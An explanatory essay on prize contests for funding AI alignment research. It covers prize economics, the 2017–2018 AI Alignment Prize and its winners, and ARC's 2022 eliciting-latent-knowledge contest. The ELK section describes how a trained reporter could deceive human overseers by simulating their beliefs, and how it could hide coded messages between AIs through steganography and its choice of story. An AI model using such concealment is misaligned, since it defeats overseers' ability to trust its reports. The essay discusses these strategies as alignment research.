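# Prize contests as a way of funding AI alignment research

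## How a research prize works and how it differs from a grant

AI alignment is research on making advanced AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. Engineers train these systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, and training can produce a system that pursues goals nobody intended.

A funder pays a grant to a researcher before the work begins, based on a proposal or track record. A prize contest is a public offer to pay for the best work, or for work that meets a stated standard, and judges assess the results after researchers submit them. Economists call grants "push" funding because they subsidise the inputs to research, and prizes "pull" funding because only a result earns the money.

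Prize contests date back to at least 1714, when the British government offered £20,000 for a way to measure longitude. AI alignment has had two, the AI Alignment Prize of 2017–2018 and a 2022 contest run by the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

### Who bears the loss at each step

A contest starts with the funder announcing what it wants, and a mistake at this stage can make the whole contest fail. In 1994 the Rockefeller Foundation offered $1 million for a cheap diagnostic test for gonorrhoea and chlamydia, but nobody ever claimed the prize. In *Innovation inducement prizes*, the economist Heidi Williams relays one explanation, that the foundation asked for too much at once: 99% accuracy, a cost under 25 cents per use, and results that a health worker with a primary education could read after two hours' training. Because nobody won, the foundation kept its money, and anyone who had tried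 to meet the specification would have had to cover their own costs.

Next, researchers do the work at their own expense, which is the biggest difference between a prize and a grant. Maurer and Scotchmer (2003), in *Procuring Knowledge*, point out that a grant-maker cannot make sure a proposal is feasible or get the money back if the project fails. The grant-maker therefore carries the risk of failure, whereas in a contest the researcher does. Contestants also risk succeeding but coming second, a risk grant-holders don't face in the same form.

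By the time the judges compare the entries, the entrants have already spent their money and effort, and they depend on the judges' competence and the sponsor's good faith. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) describes the case of John Harrison, who solved the longitude problem in the 1750s after decades of experiments but waited until 1773 for partial payment because of a bitter dispute over the conditions. For this reason, Maurer and Scotchmer argue that an outside enforcer, such as a court, must be able to observe something about the merits of a result. It also helps if the sponsor runs prizes repeatedly and has a reputation to protect.

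The judges can also protect the funder by withholding the prize. In 1877 the Royal Agricultural Society of England offered a gold medal for a machine that would bind sheaves of corn, tested the entries in a field, and did not award it because none worked well enough. An improved machine won the medal the next year.

The funder pays last, and only for success. Researchers who know that most attempts fail will therefore enter only if the prize also makes up for the failures. Maurer and Scotchmer give the example of drug development, where by the industry's own estimate fewer than one effort in five produces a successful drug. If only successes earn anything, each one has to earn at least five times the average cost of an attempt. Either the funder covers the cost of failure through a larger prize, or the losers absorb it.

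Contests also differ in how much the funder specifies at the start. In a posed problem, the funder states one problem and the standard an answer must meet. The Wolfskehl Prize, for the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, is a very clear example. An open call accepts any work on a broad subject, and judges rank the entries by their own opinion. Google ran something close to an open call in 2002, when it asked programmers for code that "does something interesting" with a library of web pages, and chose an entry that let users limit a search to a geographic area. Any competent programmer could have built that once they had thought of it, so Google mostly gained the idea. An open call can bring in ideas that the funder had not known to ask for, but entrants have to guess what the judges will like. ARC's contest was a posed problem, and the AI Alignment Prize was an open call.

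Prizes also differ in timing. A funder announces an inducement prize in advance to bring about new work, while a recognition prize, such as a Nobel, honours finished work. In practice the two can overlap, because an open call can easily pay for papers that their authors would have written anyway. A funder hoping to speed up a field wants additional research, meaning research that nobody would have done, or published, without the funding.

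### What an entrant can expect to earn

In a hypothetical contest with a $5,000 prize, an entry takes 40 hours and one entrant has a 10% chance of winning. On average she wins $500, or $12.50 an hour. If the number of equally good entrants doubles, her chance halves, and so does her expected wage, to $6.25. To match a job that pays $50 an hour, she would need a 40% chance of winning the $5,000, or a 10% chance of winning $20,000.

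The average flatters the deal, since nine times out of ten she earns nothing for a week's work. How much that matters depends on how much money she has. Economists often model dislike of risk by assuming that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, so that each doubling of a person's wealth is worth the same to them. On that assumption, an entrant with $1,000 in the bank would swap her 10% chance for a sure payment *x* that solves

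log(1,000 + *x*) = 0.9 log(1,000) + 0.1 log(6,000),

which gives about $196, or $4.90 an hour. With $50,000 in the bank she would hold out for about $479, or just under $12 an hour. The offer is the same, and it is worth less than half as much to the poorer entrant.

Someone living from month to month may be unable to work unpaid for a week, however good the odds of winning are. Delaney, in *AI safety prizes*, an essay on when to use push and pull funding, lists poverty and risk aversion among the main drawbacks of prizes and suggests combining the two kinds of funding. Williams reports a related worry that academics may only be able to pursue a prize when the work fits alongside research that already has other funding. If so, a contest depends on salaries and grants that others pay.

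Delaney also notes that a funder whose investments are growing fast benefits from paying later, as a prize allows. A reader replied under the essay that this helps only if the funder expects higher returns than the entrants do, because if everyone can double their money in a year, a researcher values £2 million next year no more than £1 million today.

People often enter prize contests because winning is worth more than the prize money. The cash prizes at the Royal Agricultural Society's shows came to roughly a third of the sale price of a single winning machine. In 1848 the manufacturers agreed unanimously that even a winner did not recover his expenses and lost time, but they kept entering because the Society's mark of approval helped them sell machines. Modern contests show the same pattern on a larger scale. Challenge Works (2026), an organisation that designs and runs prizes, summarises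 a study by Kay of the Ansari X Prize, which offered $10 million for a private crewed spacecraft. The teams spent over $100 million in total, so the prize covered less than a tenth of their spending. Many teams, especially newcomers to the field, cared more about publicity and credibility than about the prize money. The winner signed a $250 million contract with Virgin Galactic shortly afterwards.

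Reputation does not provide immediate income either, so it favours entrants who can wait for it to lead to a job or a contract.

### When economists expect a prize to do better

The economic theory is mostly about what the funder and the researcher each know. In Brian Wright's 1983 model, as summarised by Challenge Works, the choice between patents, prizes and research contracts depends on how much the funder knows about a project's costs and value compared with the researcher. If the work is routine and likely to succeed, the funder should hire someone to do it. Prizes look better when research costs are uncertain and capable researchers are scarce or hard to find.

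Delaney argues that if the winner is obvious, the funder should fund them in advance. A grant-maker has to pick people, and applicants know things about their own abilities that they can't easily prove. A contest lets them act on that knowledge by putting their own time into an entry.

The funder must also be able to recognise success without much effort. A mathematical proof is far easier to check than to find, but a policy proposal may be harder to judge than to come up with, and judging then takes up the time of the experts the field is short of. In basic research, often nobody can describe the result in advance. Williams finds widespread agreement that prizes typically cannot support basic research for this reason, and that grants suit it better.

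Entrants also need to be able to finance themselves, with the consequences shown in the $12.50 example. Who enters also depends on what else people could do with their ideas. *Prestige and Profit*, a study of several thousand prizes that the Royal Society of Arts offered between 1750 and 1850, matches the prizes with patent records and finds that inventors whose work was valuable in the marketplace typically took out patents and bypassed the prizes. The Society at first refused to reward patented inventions, which pushed inventors to choose between the two, and most modern contests have no such rule. Still, a contest draws its entries from people who have nothing better to do with the idea, so a funder should ask who those people are.

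The best-known drawback of prizes is duplicated effort. If ten people each spend 40 hours on the same problem and one wins, the field has used 400 hours to get one prize-winning answer. A 1995 model by Taylor implies that free entry wastes resources this way and that sponsors should limit the number of entrants with an entry fee or a shortlist. But Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani examined 9,661 software contests and, in Challenge Works's summary, found that extra competitors had both good and bad effects. They lowered average performance, presumably because each had less chance of winning, but raised the odds that somebody would find an exceptional solution. The second effect was larger on problems that drew on several fields of knowledge, where nobody knew the right approach. On simpler problems, more entrants made the results worse.

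Competition also gives entrants a reason to withhold unfinished results, since publishing them may help a rival win. A researcher on a grant loses little by publishing such results. Delaney suggests intermediate prizes for partial results, and even for promising failures, on condition that entrants share what they found.

Entrants also tailor their work to the judging. If the criteria are written down, they will look for the easiest way to meet them, including ways the funder did not intend. A panel of experts avoids some of that, but entrants can then write what they think the panel wants to hear. One group of electric utilities guarded against the first problem when it offered $30 million for an energy-efficient refrigerator. Whirlpool won on the technical specification in 1993, but most of the money depended on selling 250,000 units by 1997. Sales fell short, and Williams considers it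 a strength of the contest that the sponsors did not pay for a refrigerator that customers didn't want. Research papers have no equivalent of a sales target, or at least none that can be measured in time for the judging.

### Evidence from other fields

To show that a prize produced additional research, a study has to estimate what researchers would have done without it, and few studies do this successfully. Williams described the body of evidence as very small, and Challenge Works, which has reason to favor prizes, said in 2026 that robust evidence on their effects is lacking.

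The strongest study of inducement prizes, by Brunt and colleagues, covers 15,032 entries to the Royal Agricultural Society's farm machinery competitions between 1839 and 1939. It compares the prizes on offer in each category of machine with the number of entrants and British patents. From 1856 to 1872, the Society rotated its prizes among groups of machines on a fixed three-year cycle. This makes it unlikely that the Society was just offering prizes in areas that were already booming, since the booms would have had to follow the same cycle by chance.

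Over the whole century, doubling the prize money was associated with 7% more entrants, and each extra medal with 12% more. Entries rose with the number of cash awards but not with their size. The results on patents are less consistent, with no statistically significant effect over the full period. In the rotation years, each extra medal was associated with 8% more patents and with 18% more patents whose owners later paid a £50 renewal fee, though the second figure weakens after controlling for cash prizes. Doubling the prize money raised patents by less than 1%.

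Brunt and colleagues examined whether these were new inventions or inventors had just moved over from other machines. They tracked people who entered repeatedly, found no significant tendency to switch towards categories with prizes, and concluded in 2011 that redirected effort could not explain the gain. In the published abstract of *Inducement prizes and innovation*, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012) are more cautious and say that redirection explains part of it. Some inventors may also have held back a machine until its prize year. The study therefore supports a real effect of uncertain size, in a trade where a medal helped to sell the product.

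Kay's work on space prizes is weaker evidence about what prizes cause, because it rests on two prominent cases. Kay judged that the Ansari X Prize sped up projects already under way, while a $2 million contest for lunar landers prompted work in a niche where nobody had been active. The lunar lander contest drew an estimated $20 million of investment.

Graff Zivin and Lyons ran a randomised trial of how to divide prize money. They split the participants in a software contest into two groups with the same $15,000 purse. One group competed for a single prize, and in the other the ten best proposals shared the money. Challenge Works reports that about a third of each group submitted something and that average quality was similar. The single prize produced more novel proposals, by about 25% among teams and hardly at all among individuals. Participants who disliked risk did not become more adventurous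 when the stakes rose. The trial had no group that received grants, so it does not show how prizes compare with grants.

The largest dataset on prizes covers recognition prizes. *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) matched each of 11,539 topics associated with scientific prizewinners to five topics in the same discipline that had grown at the same rate for the previous ten years. Ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics were producing 40% more papers and attracting 37% more new scientists than the matched topics. In a subset of 2,853 topics funded by the US National Institutes of Health, differences in that funding did not explain the growth. Prize money itself was associated with only 1.9% more growth in citations.

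Jin and colleagues rightly treat the link as a correlation. The experts on prize committees may be good at spotting a subject that is about to grow quickly for reasons that don't show up in ten years of publication counts.

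## The AI Alignment Prize of 2017–2018

On 3 November 2017 Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev offered $5,000 for new ideas about AI alignment. They announced the prize on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the early writing on alignment appeared, and had no organisation backing them. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who later founded the Alignment Research Center, provided the money. Mowshowitz and Slepnev ran three more rounds with larger prize pools and had awarded $60,000 in total when they ended the contest in January 2019.

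### What the organisers asked for

In *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) asked for novel technical, philosophical or strategic work. Entries could be any length, but their authors had to publish them online for the first time during the contest. The organisers excluded general AI research, and also work on the dangers of existing machine learning systems unless that work bore on future systems smarter than humans. When a professional researcher asked whether to leave the contest to newcomers, the organisers replied that they didn't want to exclude experts.

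Entrants posted a link in the comments or sent an email. They submitted papers, blog posts, Google documents and at least one Tumblr post. The organisers judged the entries subjectively, and Christiano had the final say.

Subjective judging allowed the prize to reward work that nobody had asked for, including two entries that a contest with a set problem would probably have excluded. Caspar Oesterheld, of the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), noticed that the suggested topics did not include decision theory, entered his work on it anyway, and won $2,000. John Maxwell, who had no affiliation, won the same amount. The judges admitted they weren't fans of his proposal, but gave him the prize because they liked the philosophical ideas that came with it.

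The organisers also offered feedback to people who entered early, so that they could improve their work before the deadline. They advised Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, to add simple real-world examples to each section of the post that went on to win the first round. One reader pointed out that late entrants could learn from the entries already posted, which gave anyone mainly interested in winning a reason to wait. The offer of feedback partly offset this incentive, because people who waited would miss it. One person who entered close to the deadline got comments only after the results, on request.

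Winners received attention as well as money. When a reader asked for links to every first-round entry, an organiser declined, because much of the prize's value came from promoting only the winners.

### Rounds, winners and payments

Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) signed the first round's results. Mowshowitz and Slepnev signed the results of the other three rounds without Christiano, who continued to fund the prize. The rules for the first two rounds named Christiano as final judge, and the organisers did not restate who had the final say after that.

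| Round | Entries | Announced pool | Paid | Paid per entry | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 3 November to 31 December 2017 | over 40 | $5,000 | $15,000 | about $375 | Scott Garrabrant, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, $5,000; Tobias Baumann, *Using Surrogate Goals to Deflect Threats*, $2,000; Vanessa Kosoy, work on delegative reinforcement learning, $2,000; John Maxwell, *Friendly AI through Ontology Autogeneration*, $2,000; Alex Mennen, posts on legibility to other agents and on learning the goals of simple agents, $2,000; Caspar Oesterheld, a post and a paper on which decision theories AI training would produce, $2,000 |
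| 2: 15 January to 1 April 2018 | 37 | at least $10,000 | $15,000 | about $405 | Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, *The Alignment Problem for History-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learners*, $5,000; Scott Garrabrant, several LessWrong posts, $4,000; Stuart Armstrong, *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* and other posts, $3,000; Vanessa Kosoy, *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, $2,000; Alex Zhu, several LessWrong posts, $1,000 |
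| 3: 15 April to 30 June 2018 | 12 (participants) | at least $10,000 | $10,000 | about $833 | Vanessa Kosoy, *The Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda*, $7,500; Alexander Turner, *Worrying About the Vase: Whitelisting* and *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*, $2,500 |
| 4: 15 July to 31 December 2018 | 10 | at least $10,000 | $20,000 | $2,000 | Alexander Turner, *Penalizing Impact via Attainable Utility Preservation*, $7,500; Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, *Embedded Agency*, $7,500; Ryan Carey, *Addressing three problems with counterfactual corrigibility*, $2,500; Wei Dai, *Three AI Safety Related Ideas* and *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, $2,500 |

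The LessWrong summary page gives the total as $50,000. This is an error, because the amounts it lists for the four rounds also add up to $60,000.

The organisers paid more than they had promised in every round except the third. In the first round, they tripled the pool and named six winners, although their rules allowed at most five.

Four people received $38,000, nearly two-thirds of the total prize money. Kosoy won three times, for $11,500 in all, and Turner twice, for $10,000. Garrabrant won $9,000 alone and shared another $7,500 with Demski. In the second round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) gave first prize to a 67-page paper that was already under way, and one reader thought this defeated the purpose of a prize.

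### What became of the winning work

Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* starts from Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. Garrabrant described four ways a proxy (the thing someone measures) can diverge from the goal, and illustrated them with height as a proxy for basketball skill.

In a regressional failure, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest score also selects for noise. If the goal and the noise are independent and have the same bell-shaped spread around zero, a candidate who scores 4 has a true value of 2 on average. In an extremal failure, someone pushes the proxy beyond the range where the pattern held. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, for example, but the tallest man on record needed leg braces to walk. In a causal failure, someone changes the proxy in a way that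 doesn't affect the goal, or mistakes which one causes the other, like a person who takes up basketball to grow taller. An adversarial failure involves somebody else with different aims, such as a player who lies about his height.

The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. If noise is the only problem, the option with the highest score is still the best choice. When extremal failure is a risk, it is safer to pick an option with a high but not extraordinary score.

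David Manheim helped Garrabrant turn the post into a more detailed paper, which MIRI publicised in *New paper* (2018). Manheim entered it in the second round but did not win. Researchers still cite the paper in work on reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists all four types and describes as useful their distinction between harmless drift and deliberate exploitation. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), on AI systems that learn to exploit gaps in regulations, cites the paper only for the general law. Both citations appear in surveys of earlier research, so they are good evidence that the vocabulary has lasted, but weak evidence that it has helped anyone build a safer system.

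Later researchers have put Turner's work to more direct use. Turner was a student and former intern at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which announced his win (CHAI, 2019). He wanted to limit side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase because nobody had told it not to. His third-round entry gave the AI a list of permitted changes to its surroundings. Such a system can become "clingy", meaning it tries to stop other people from changing things too, and Turner's second post proposed a way around this.

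By the fourth round he had a different method, attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the AI some auxiliary goals, which need not have anything to do with its task, and subtracts reward whenever an action changes how well the AI could pursue them. In simplified form, the reward for action *a* in situation *s* is

*R*(*s*, *a*) − (*λ*/*n*) Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, do nothing)|.

Here *R* is the ordinary reward for the task, *n* is the number of auxiliary goals, *Qᵢ* is how much the AI could expect to achieve on auxiliary goal *i* afterwards, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an action earns 10 points and shifts the AI's prospects on two auxiliary goals by 6 and 2 points. With *λ* = 1 the penalty is 4, so the action is still worth taking. With *λ* = 3 the penalty is 12, so the AI does better by doing nothing. Gains count as much as losses, so the penalty also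 applies when the AI acquires abilities it doesn't need.

Turner published a version with Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli at a 2020 conference on AI ethics. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), a paper on designing goals that accept updates, cites it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses the penalty as one of five parts of an AI's objective. The other four are deference to people, keeping the off switch available, truthfulness and the task itself. Its proofs guarantee good behaviour only if engineers can estimate each part reliably. Existing ways of measuring impact work on chats of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), but agents that use tools for hours would need richer data.

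Someone also has to choose the formula's *λ*, and a bad choice makes the AI either reckless or useless. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts *λ* while the system runs, which gives a formal guarantee on how often the system breaks its limits. The paper also replaces *Q*, which can be hard to calculate, with any scoring function the designer chooses.

*Embedded Agency*, the other joint winner of the fourth round, is a series of posts about a gap in the theory of rational agents. The usual theory places an agent outside its environment, like a person playing a video game. A real agent is part of the world it reasons about, so its model of the world has to be smaller than the world itself. The world may also contain other agents that are reasoning about the agent.

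The best-known theoretical ideal is AIXI, an agent devised by Marcus Hutter, who shared first prize in round two. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes one way AIXI fails. AIXI's hypotheses are the environments whose probabilities a computer program can approximate from below, and these never include a world that contains a second AIXI. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines the most direct way of making AIXI part of its environment. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this approach fails, and the paper reaches some positive results as well as negative ones.

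Part of the subject predated the series. Oesterheld was already writing about "naturalized agency" when he entered the first round in 2017. Demski and Garrabrant brought the problems together under a name that stuck, and their opening post came first when LessWrong users voted on the best posts of 2018.

Kosoy's *Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda* addresses some of the same problems with learning theory, the mathematics of how well a system can learn from experience. Many results in that field assume that the truth is among the hypotheses the learner starts with. As with AIXI, this assumption fails when the environment contains other agents as complex as the learner. Kosoy and her collaborators later developed infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis can describe only part of the world and the learner plans for the worst case in the rest.

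Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give the need for such learners as their motivation. They study a game of *T* rounds. In each round the learner picks an option, an adversary picks any distribution of outcomes that the true hypothesis allows, and the learner collects a reward. If *V*\* is the average reward per round that a learner who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee, the regret is

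*R*ₜ = *T* × *V*\* − (expected total reward).

For one version of the game, Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient method whose regret grows roughly with the square root of *T*, so playing 100 times as long cuts the average shortfall per round to about a tenth. Several slightly more general versions are NP-hard, which computer scientists generally take to mean that no efficient method exists for them.

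They call the result, which came eight years after the agenda won its prize, a small step. The same line of research includes *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) and *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). The agenda has sustained a research programme, though Kosoy has done much of the work, and the results are still far from a method for aligning a deployed system.

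### Why entries fell

The number of entries fell from each round to the next, while the average payment per entry rose from about $375 to $2,000. At the earlier example's rate of $50 an hour, $375 covers seven and a half hours of work and $2,000 covers 40. The share of entries that won a prize rose from about 15% in the first round to 40% in the last.

The drop in entries between the second and third rounds may be smaller than it looks. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) counted participants in the third round, whereas they had previously counted entries, and some people had submitted several pieces at once. Even so, submissions clearly declined overall, from more than 20 entries a month in the first round to fewer than two a month in the fourth.

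The organisers suspected that two and a half months was too short, so they gave the fourth round five and a half. They also limited each participant to one entry, which could have several parts, because people had been sending in lists of posts on different topics. They received ten entries. In January 2019, Mowshowitz and Slepnev wrote in *Announcement* that the prize had stimulated a lot of good work but was not worth continuing in its current form.

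Slepnev explained in the comments that he had suggested closing the prize and the others had agreed. He thought that novelty had drawn people to the first couple of rounds, and he had no good ideas for making the prize grow once that wore off. His main reason was that he did not enjoy working on a project that wasn't growing, even for an important cause. The summary page on LessWrong also lists the time required of the organisers as a bottleneck.

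Slepnev also doubted that more money could fix the decline. He argued that nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000, and that offering ten times as much would mostly attract bad entries. Turner's third-round prize gives some idea of how much winners earned for their time. He estimated that he had spent five to ten hours a week on whitelisting, on and off over a few months, and about 13 hours on the post about clinginess. If "a few months" means 12 weeks, his $2,500 came to between $19 and $34 an hour.

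Slepnev thought prestige was the stronger incentive, but he expected it to shrink along with the contest, because fewer entries would make winning less prestigious, which would reduce entries further. A reader objected that fewer entries also improve everyone's chances, so the number should settle somewhere above zero. The contest never properly tested the reader's argument. The fourth round's 40% success rate didn't bring people back, which seems to favour Slepnev, but nobody could have known that rate until the round was over. Potential entrants had only the third round to go by, when two of 12 participants won, about the same proportion as in the first. A fifth round would have been the first chance to see whether the higher success rate attracted anyone.

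Other readers suggested that newcomers had been discouraged. One guessed that about 30 people had tried early on and given up when they saw how polished the winning entries were. Another thought that people might not want to compete with experienced researchers who already had funding. The contest may also have used up a backlog of work that researchers had been meaning to finish. Garrabrant, for example, thanked the organisers for motivating him to write a post he had been putting off.

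Mowshowitz promised in the same discussion to write up what he had learned from running the prize, and told readers to pester him if he hadn't done it within a month. Several did, and one eventually looked through his posts since January and found no such write-up. He seems never to have published one, so the explanation for the decline rests mostly on Slepnev's comments and readers' guesses.

### Christiano's offer to his critics

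In March 2018, while the second round was still open, Christiano (2018) started a separate $10,000 contest with *Prize for probable problems*, which asked for the best evidence that his preferred approach to alignment was doomed. In that approach, called iterated amplification, a person works with AI assistants on tasks too hard for either alone, engineers train a faster assistant to imitate the team, and the process repeats. It can fail if small errors build up with each repetition, or if the assistants stop being corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction from people.

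Christiano accepted criticism published before he made the offer. He particularly wanted arguments that raised a problem and showed that the natural ways of fixing it would fail. He said he made no promise that his judging decisions would be defensible.

Christiano gave $5,000 to Wei Dai for a post and discussion about the difficulty of learning corrigibility in small pieces. A user called eric_langlois won $3,000 for one point in a comment. Christiano hoped to protect the system from malicious inputs by showing each worker only a little information, but eric_langlois argued that even if nobody could corrupt a single worker, the workers together could probably still carry out any computation, so the right input might make the whole system produce anything. William_S received $2,000 for explaining a constraint on the design that would make people less optimistic about it.

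Christiano said the contest helped clarify his thinking. The contest came much closer to posing a set problem than the AI Alignment Prize did, since every entrant criticized the same proposal and the judge was the person who knew it best.

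## ARC's 2022 contest on eliciting latent knowledge

In January and February 2022, ARC held a contest for proposals on how to train an AI to say honestly what it knows, even when people cannot check the answer. ARC calls this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The knowledge is latent because it is inside the system but does not show in its output. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, more than four times what the AI Alignment Prize paid over four rounds.

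### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem with a toy example. An AI guards a diamond in a vault whose machinery is too complicated for a person to operate. One part of the AI, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far to predict what the camera will show if the vault carries out a possible plan. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the AI picks plans that they would approve of.

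Some plans produce good footage without keeping the diamond safe. For example, a thief might put a screen showing the diamond on its pedestal in front of the camera, then take the diamond. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must represent the screen somewhere, so in a sense it contains the information that the diamond is gone. Extra cameras help only until the AI finds a plan that makes the footage from all of them look good.

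The obvious remedy is to ask the AI. Engineers add a second component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on easy cases, where people are sure of the right answer, and hope its answers stay honest in hard ones.

Two very different reporters would pass this training. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's latent knowledge into human terms. A "human simulator" reports what a person watching the footage would believe. In easy cases people believe the truth, so the two give identical answers. When there is a screen in front of the camera, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe. If the people who label the training data make mistakes, the simulator scores better because it copies them.

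ARC approaches the problem as a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who describes a situation in which the method would still produce a dishonest reporter. This counterexample only has to be possible, not likely. Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem is hard.

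### What an entry had to survive

Many ideas for solving ELK add a penalty that is meant to make training prefer the translator. In simplified form, training picks the reporter *r* with the lowest value of

*E*(*r*) + *λC*(*r*),

where *E* is the error on the easy questions, *C* is some cost, such as the reporter's complexity or running time, and *λ* sets how much the cost matters. Both reporters answer the easy questions perfectly, so *E* is zero for both and the one with the lower *C* wins. The breaker then only has to describe a world in which the simulator costs less. If *C* measures complexity, it could be a world where the AI thinks in concepts so foreign that translating them takes an enormous program. If *C* measures running time, each human concept might depend on a large share of the predictor's huge model, so that translating takes longer than guessing what a person would think.

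ARC had listed nine features of this kind by the time it announced the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*. An entry had to work in a world with all nine, or argue that some of them were impossible or could not occur together. ARC offered $5,000 for any proposal that met this bar, which meant ARC would need a new counterexample to break it. The top prize of $50,000 was for a proposal that ARC had not considered and either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. ARC would pay amounts in between for promising ideas it already knew, and for entries that offered new counterexamples or clarified the problem.

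If several people submitted similar ideas, ARC could publish the idea with a counterexample, and later entries also had to handle that counterexample. This gave entrants a reason to submit early.

Entrants could also email ARC an outline and, if ARC had time, learn whether it was on track. ARC invited "dumb" questions in public and told entrants where it expected progress. It suspected that better training data alone would not be enough and that a solution would have to use the model's internal structure as well as its answers.

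Four people received a total of $11,000 for proposals they had already made: David Dalrymple ($5,000), Ramana Kumar ($3,000), John Maxwell ($2,000) and Yonadav Shavit ($1,000). Maxwell is presumably the same person who won $2,000 in the first round of the AI Alignment Prize. One award recipient, who had been on LessWrong for about a month, wrote that the award made them want to try harder.

The deadline was less well designed. ARC first planned to judge entries as they arrived until the end of January, but said it might stop earlier or later depending on how many it received. One reader replied that this made them much more hesitant to take part, since they might spend a lot of time on an entry and then find the contest closed. They said a fixed date would be easier to make time for. ARC later set a deadline of 15 February, though in practice entries could arrive until one of the organisers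 checked his email the next morning.

### How ARC judged one idea

More than half of the prizewinning entries that ARC listed shared an idea that grew out of a simpler one, which was to reward a reporter whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. This might favor the direct translator over the human simulator. If two vaults produce identical footage but a screen in one hides an empty pedestal, the human simulator gives the same answers about both, while the direct translator gives different ones.

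ARC's *ELK prize results* describes how a dishonest reporter would get round this. It can use the predictor's state as a source of randomness to choose among the stories a person might believe. Its answers then vary a great deal but still don't reveal whether the diamond is there. This strategy was already on ARC's list, so the best proposals of this type received only honorable mentions, worth $1,000 each.

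Random answers are varied but not very useful, so many entrants proposed rewarding usefulness instead. In the most common version, a second AI reads the reporter's answers and tries to infer the predictor's internal state from them. The reporter gets a higher reward when the second AI's inferences are more accurate. An honest description of the vault should help the second AI a lot.

The reporter can cheat here by hiding a code in its wording, a technique called steganography. "The diamond is on the pedestal" and "On the pedestal is the diamond" mean the same thing to a person, but the two AIs could learn to read them as a 0 and a 1. The reporter can also hide a code in made-up answers to questions where people don't know the truth. Twenty such yes-or-no questions leave room for over a million messages. ARC thought channels like these were essentially always available, so an entry that failed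 in this way got an honorable mention at most.

Better entries tried to stop the reporter from passing coded information in its answers. Krakovna, Varma and Kumar, in *ELK contest submission*, made the AI predict the footage using only the reporter's answers, so that omissions would make the predictions worse. To discourage codes, they suggested penalising long or unpredictable answers. Other entrants stripped out the wording, allowed only a few possible answers, or required the answers to be consistent with each other.

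To break these versions, ARC had to imagine a cleverer reporter, which would choose a complete and consistent story that fits the footage and use that choice as the code. A simple version of the code uses facts unconnected to anything else, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Engineers can leave out irrelevant questions, but where people suspect tampering, the footage also leaves many relevant facts open, including whether anyone tampered. ARC wasn't sure that a reporter could use such a code efficiently and treated the possibility as a substantial new assumption, so the proposals won prizes. Krakovna and colleagues agreed that simple penalties like theirs do not solve the harder case.

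### Winners and payments

ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* covers 30 proposals from 25 people, all submitted before 14 January. ARC awarded $70,000 in total. It reported eight winners but listed only seven people, one of them as "P". Sam Marks won the most, $20,000. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, Scott Viteri and P received $10,000 each, and Maria Shakhova $5,000. Jacob Hilton won $10,000 alone and shared another $5,000 with Holly Mandel. Holden Karnofsky's proposals would have earned $15,000, but he was ineligible because he sat on ARC's board.

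Marks proposed requiring the reporter to be continuous, with a penalty for sudden jumps in its answers. For example, in a series of thefts, the screen might go up in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until it goes up between two frames and the camera misses it. The world hardly changes from one attempt to the next, so the direct translator's answers hardly change either. The human simulator reports a theft every time until the screen becomes too fast to see, and then suddenly reports that all is well. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that describes the world in something like sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence barely alters the text but greatly changes its meaning, so an honest translation would jump as well.

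The final results grouped the winners by type of proposal.

| Proposal | ARC's counterexample | Winners listed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward the reporter for being useful to a second AI | The reporter hides a code in its choice of story | Hoagy Cunningham, Gary Dunkerley, Gabor Fuisz, Curtis Huebner, Holden Karnofsky, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, James Lucassen, John Maxwell, Edmund Mills, James Payor, Mary Phuong, Andreas Robinson, Stefan Schouten, Carl Shulman, Simon Skade; Victoria Krakovna, Ramana Kumar and Vikrant Varma |
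| Require the reporter to be continuous | Small changes inside the predictor can stand for large changes in the world | Sam Marks |
| Penalise the reporter for using too many parts of the predictor | Working out what people will believe can take fewer parts than working out the truth | Bryan Chen, Jacob Hilton, Holden Karnofsky, Thane Ruthenis, Maria Shakhova, Kevin Wang |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | The best compression may itself simulate a human | Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer; P |
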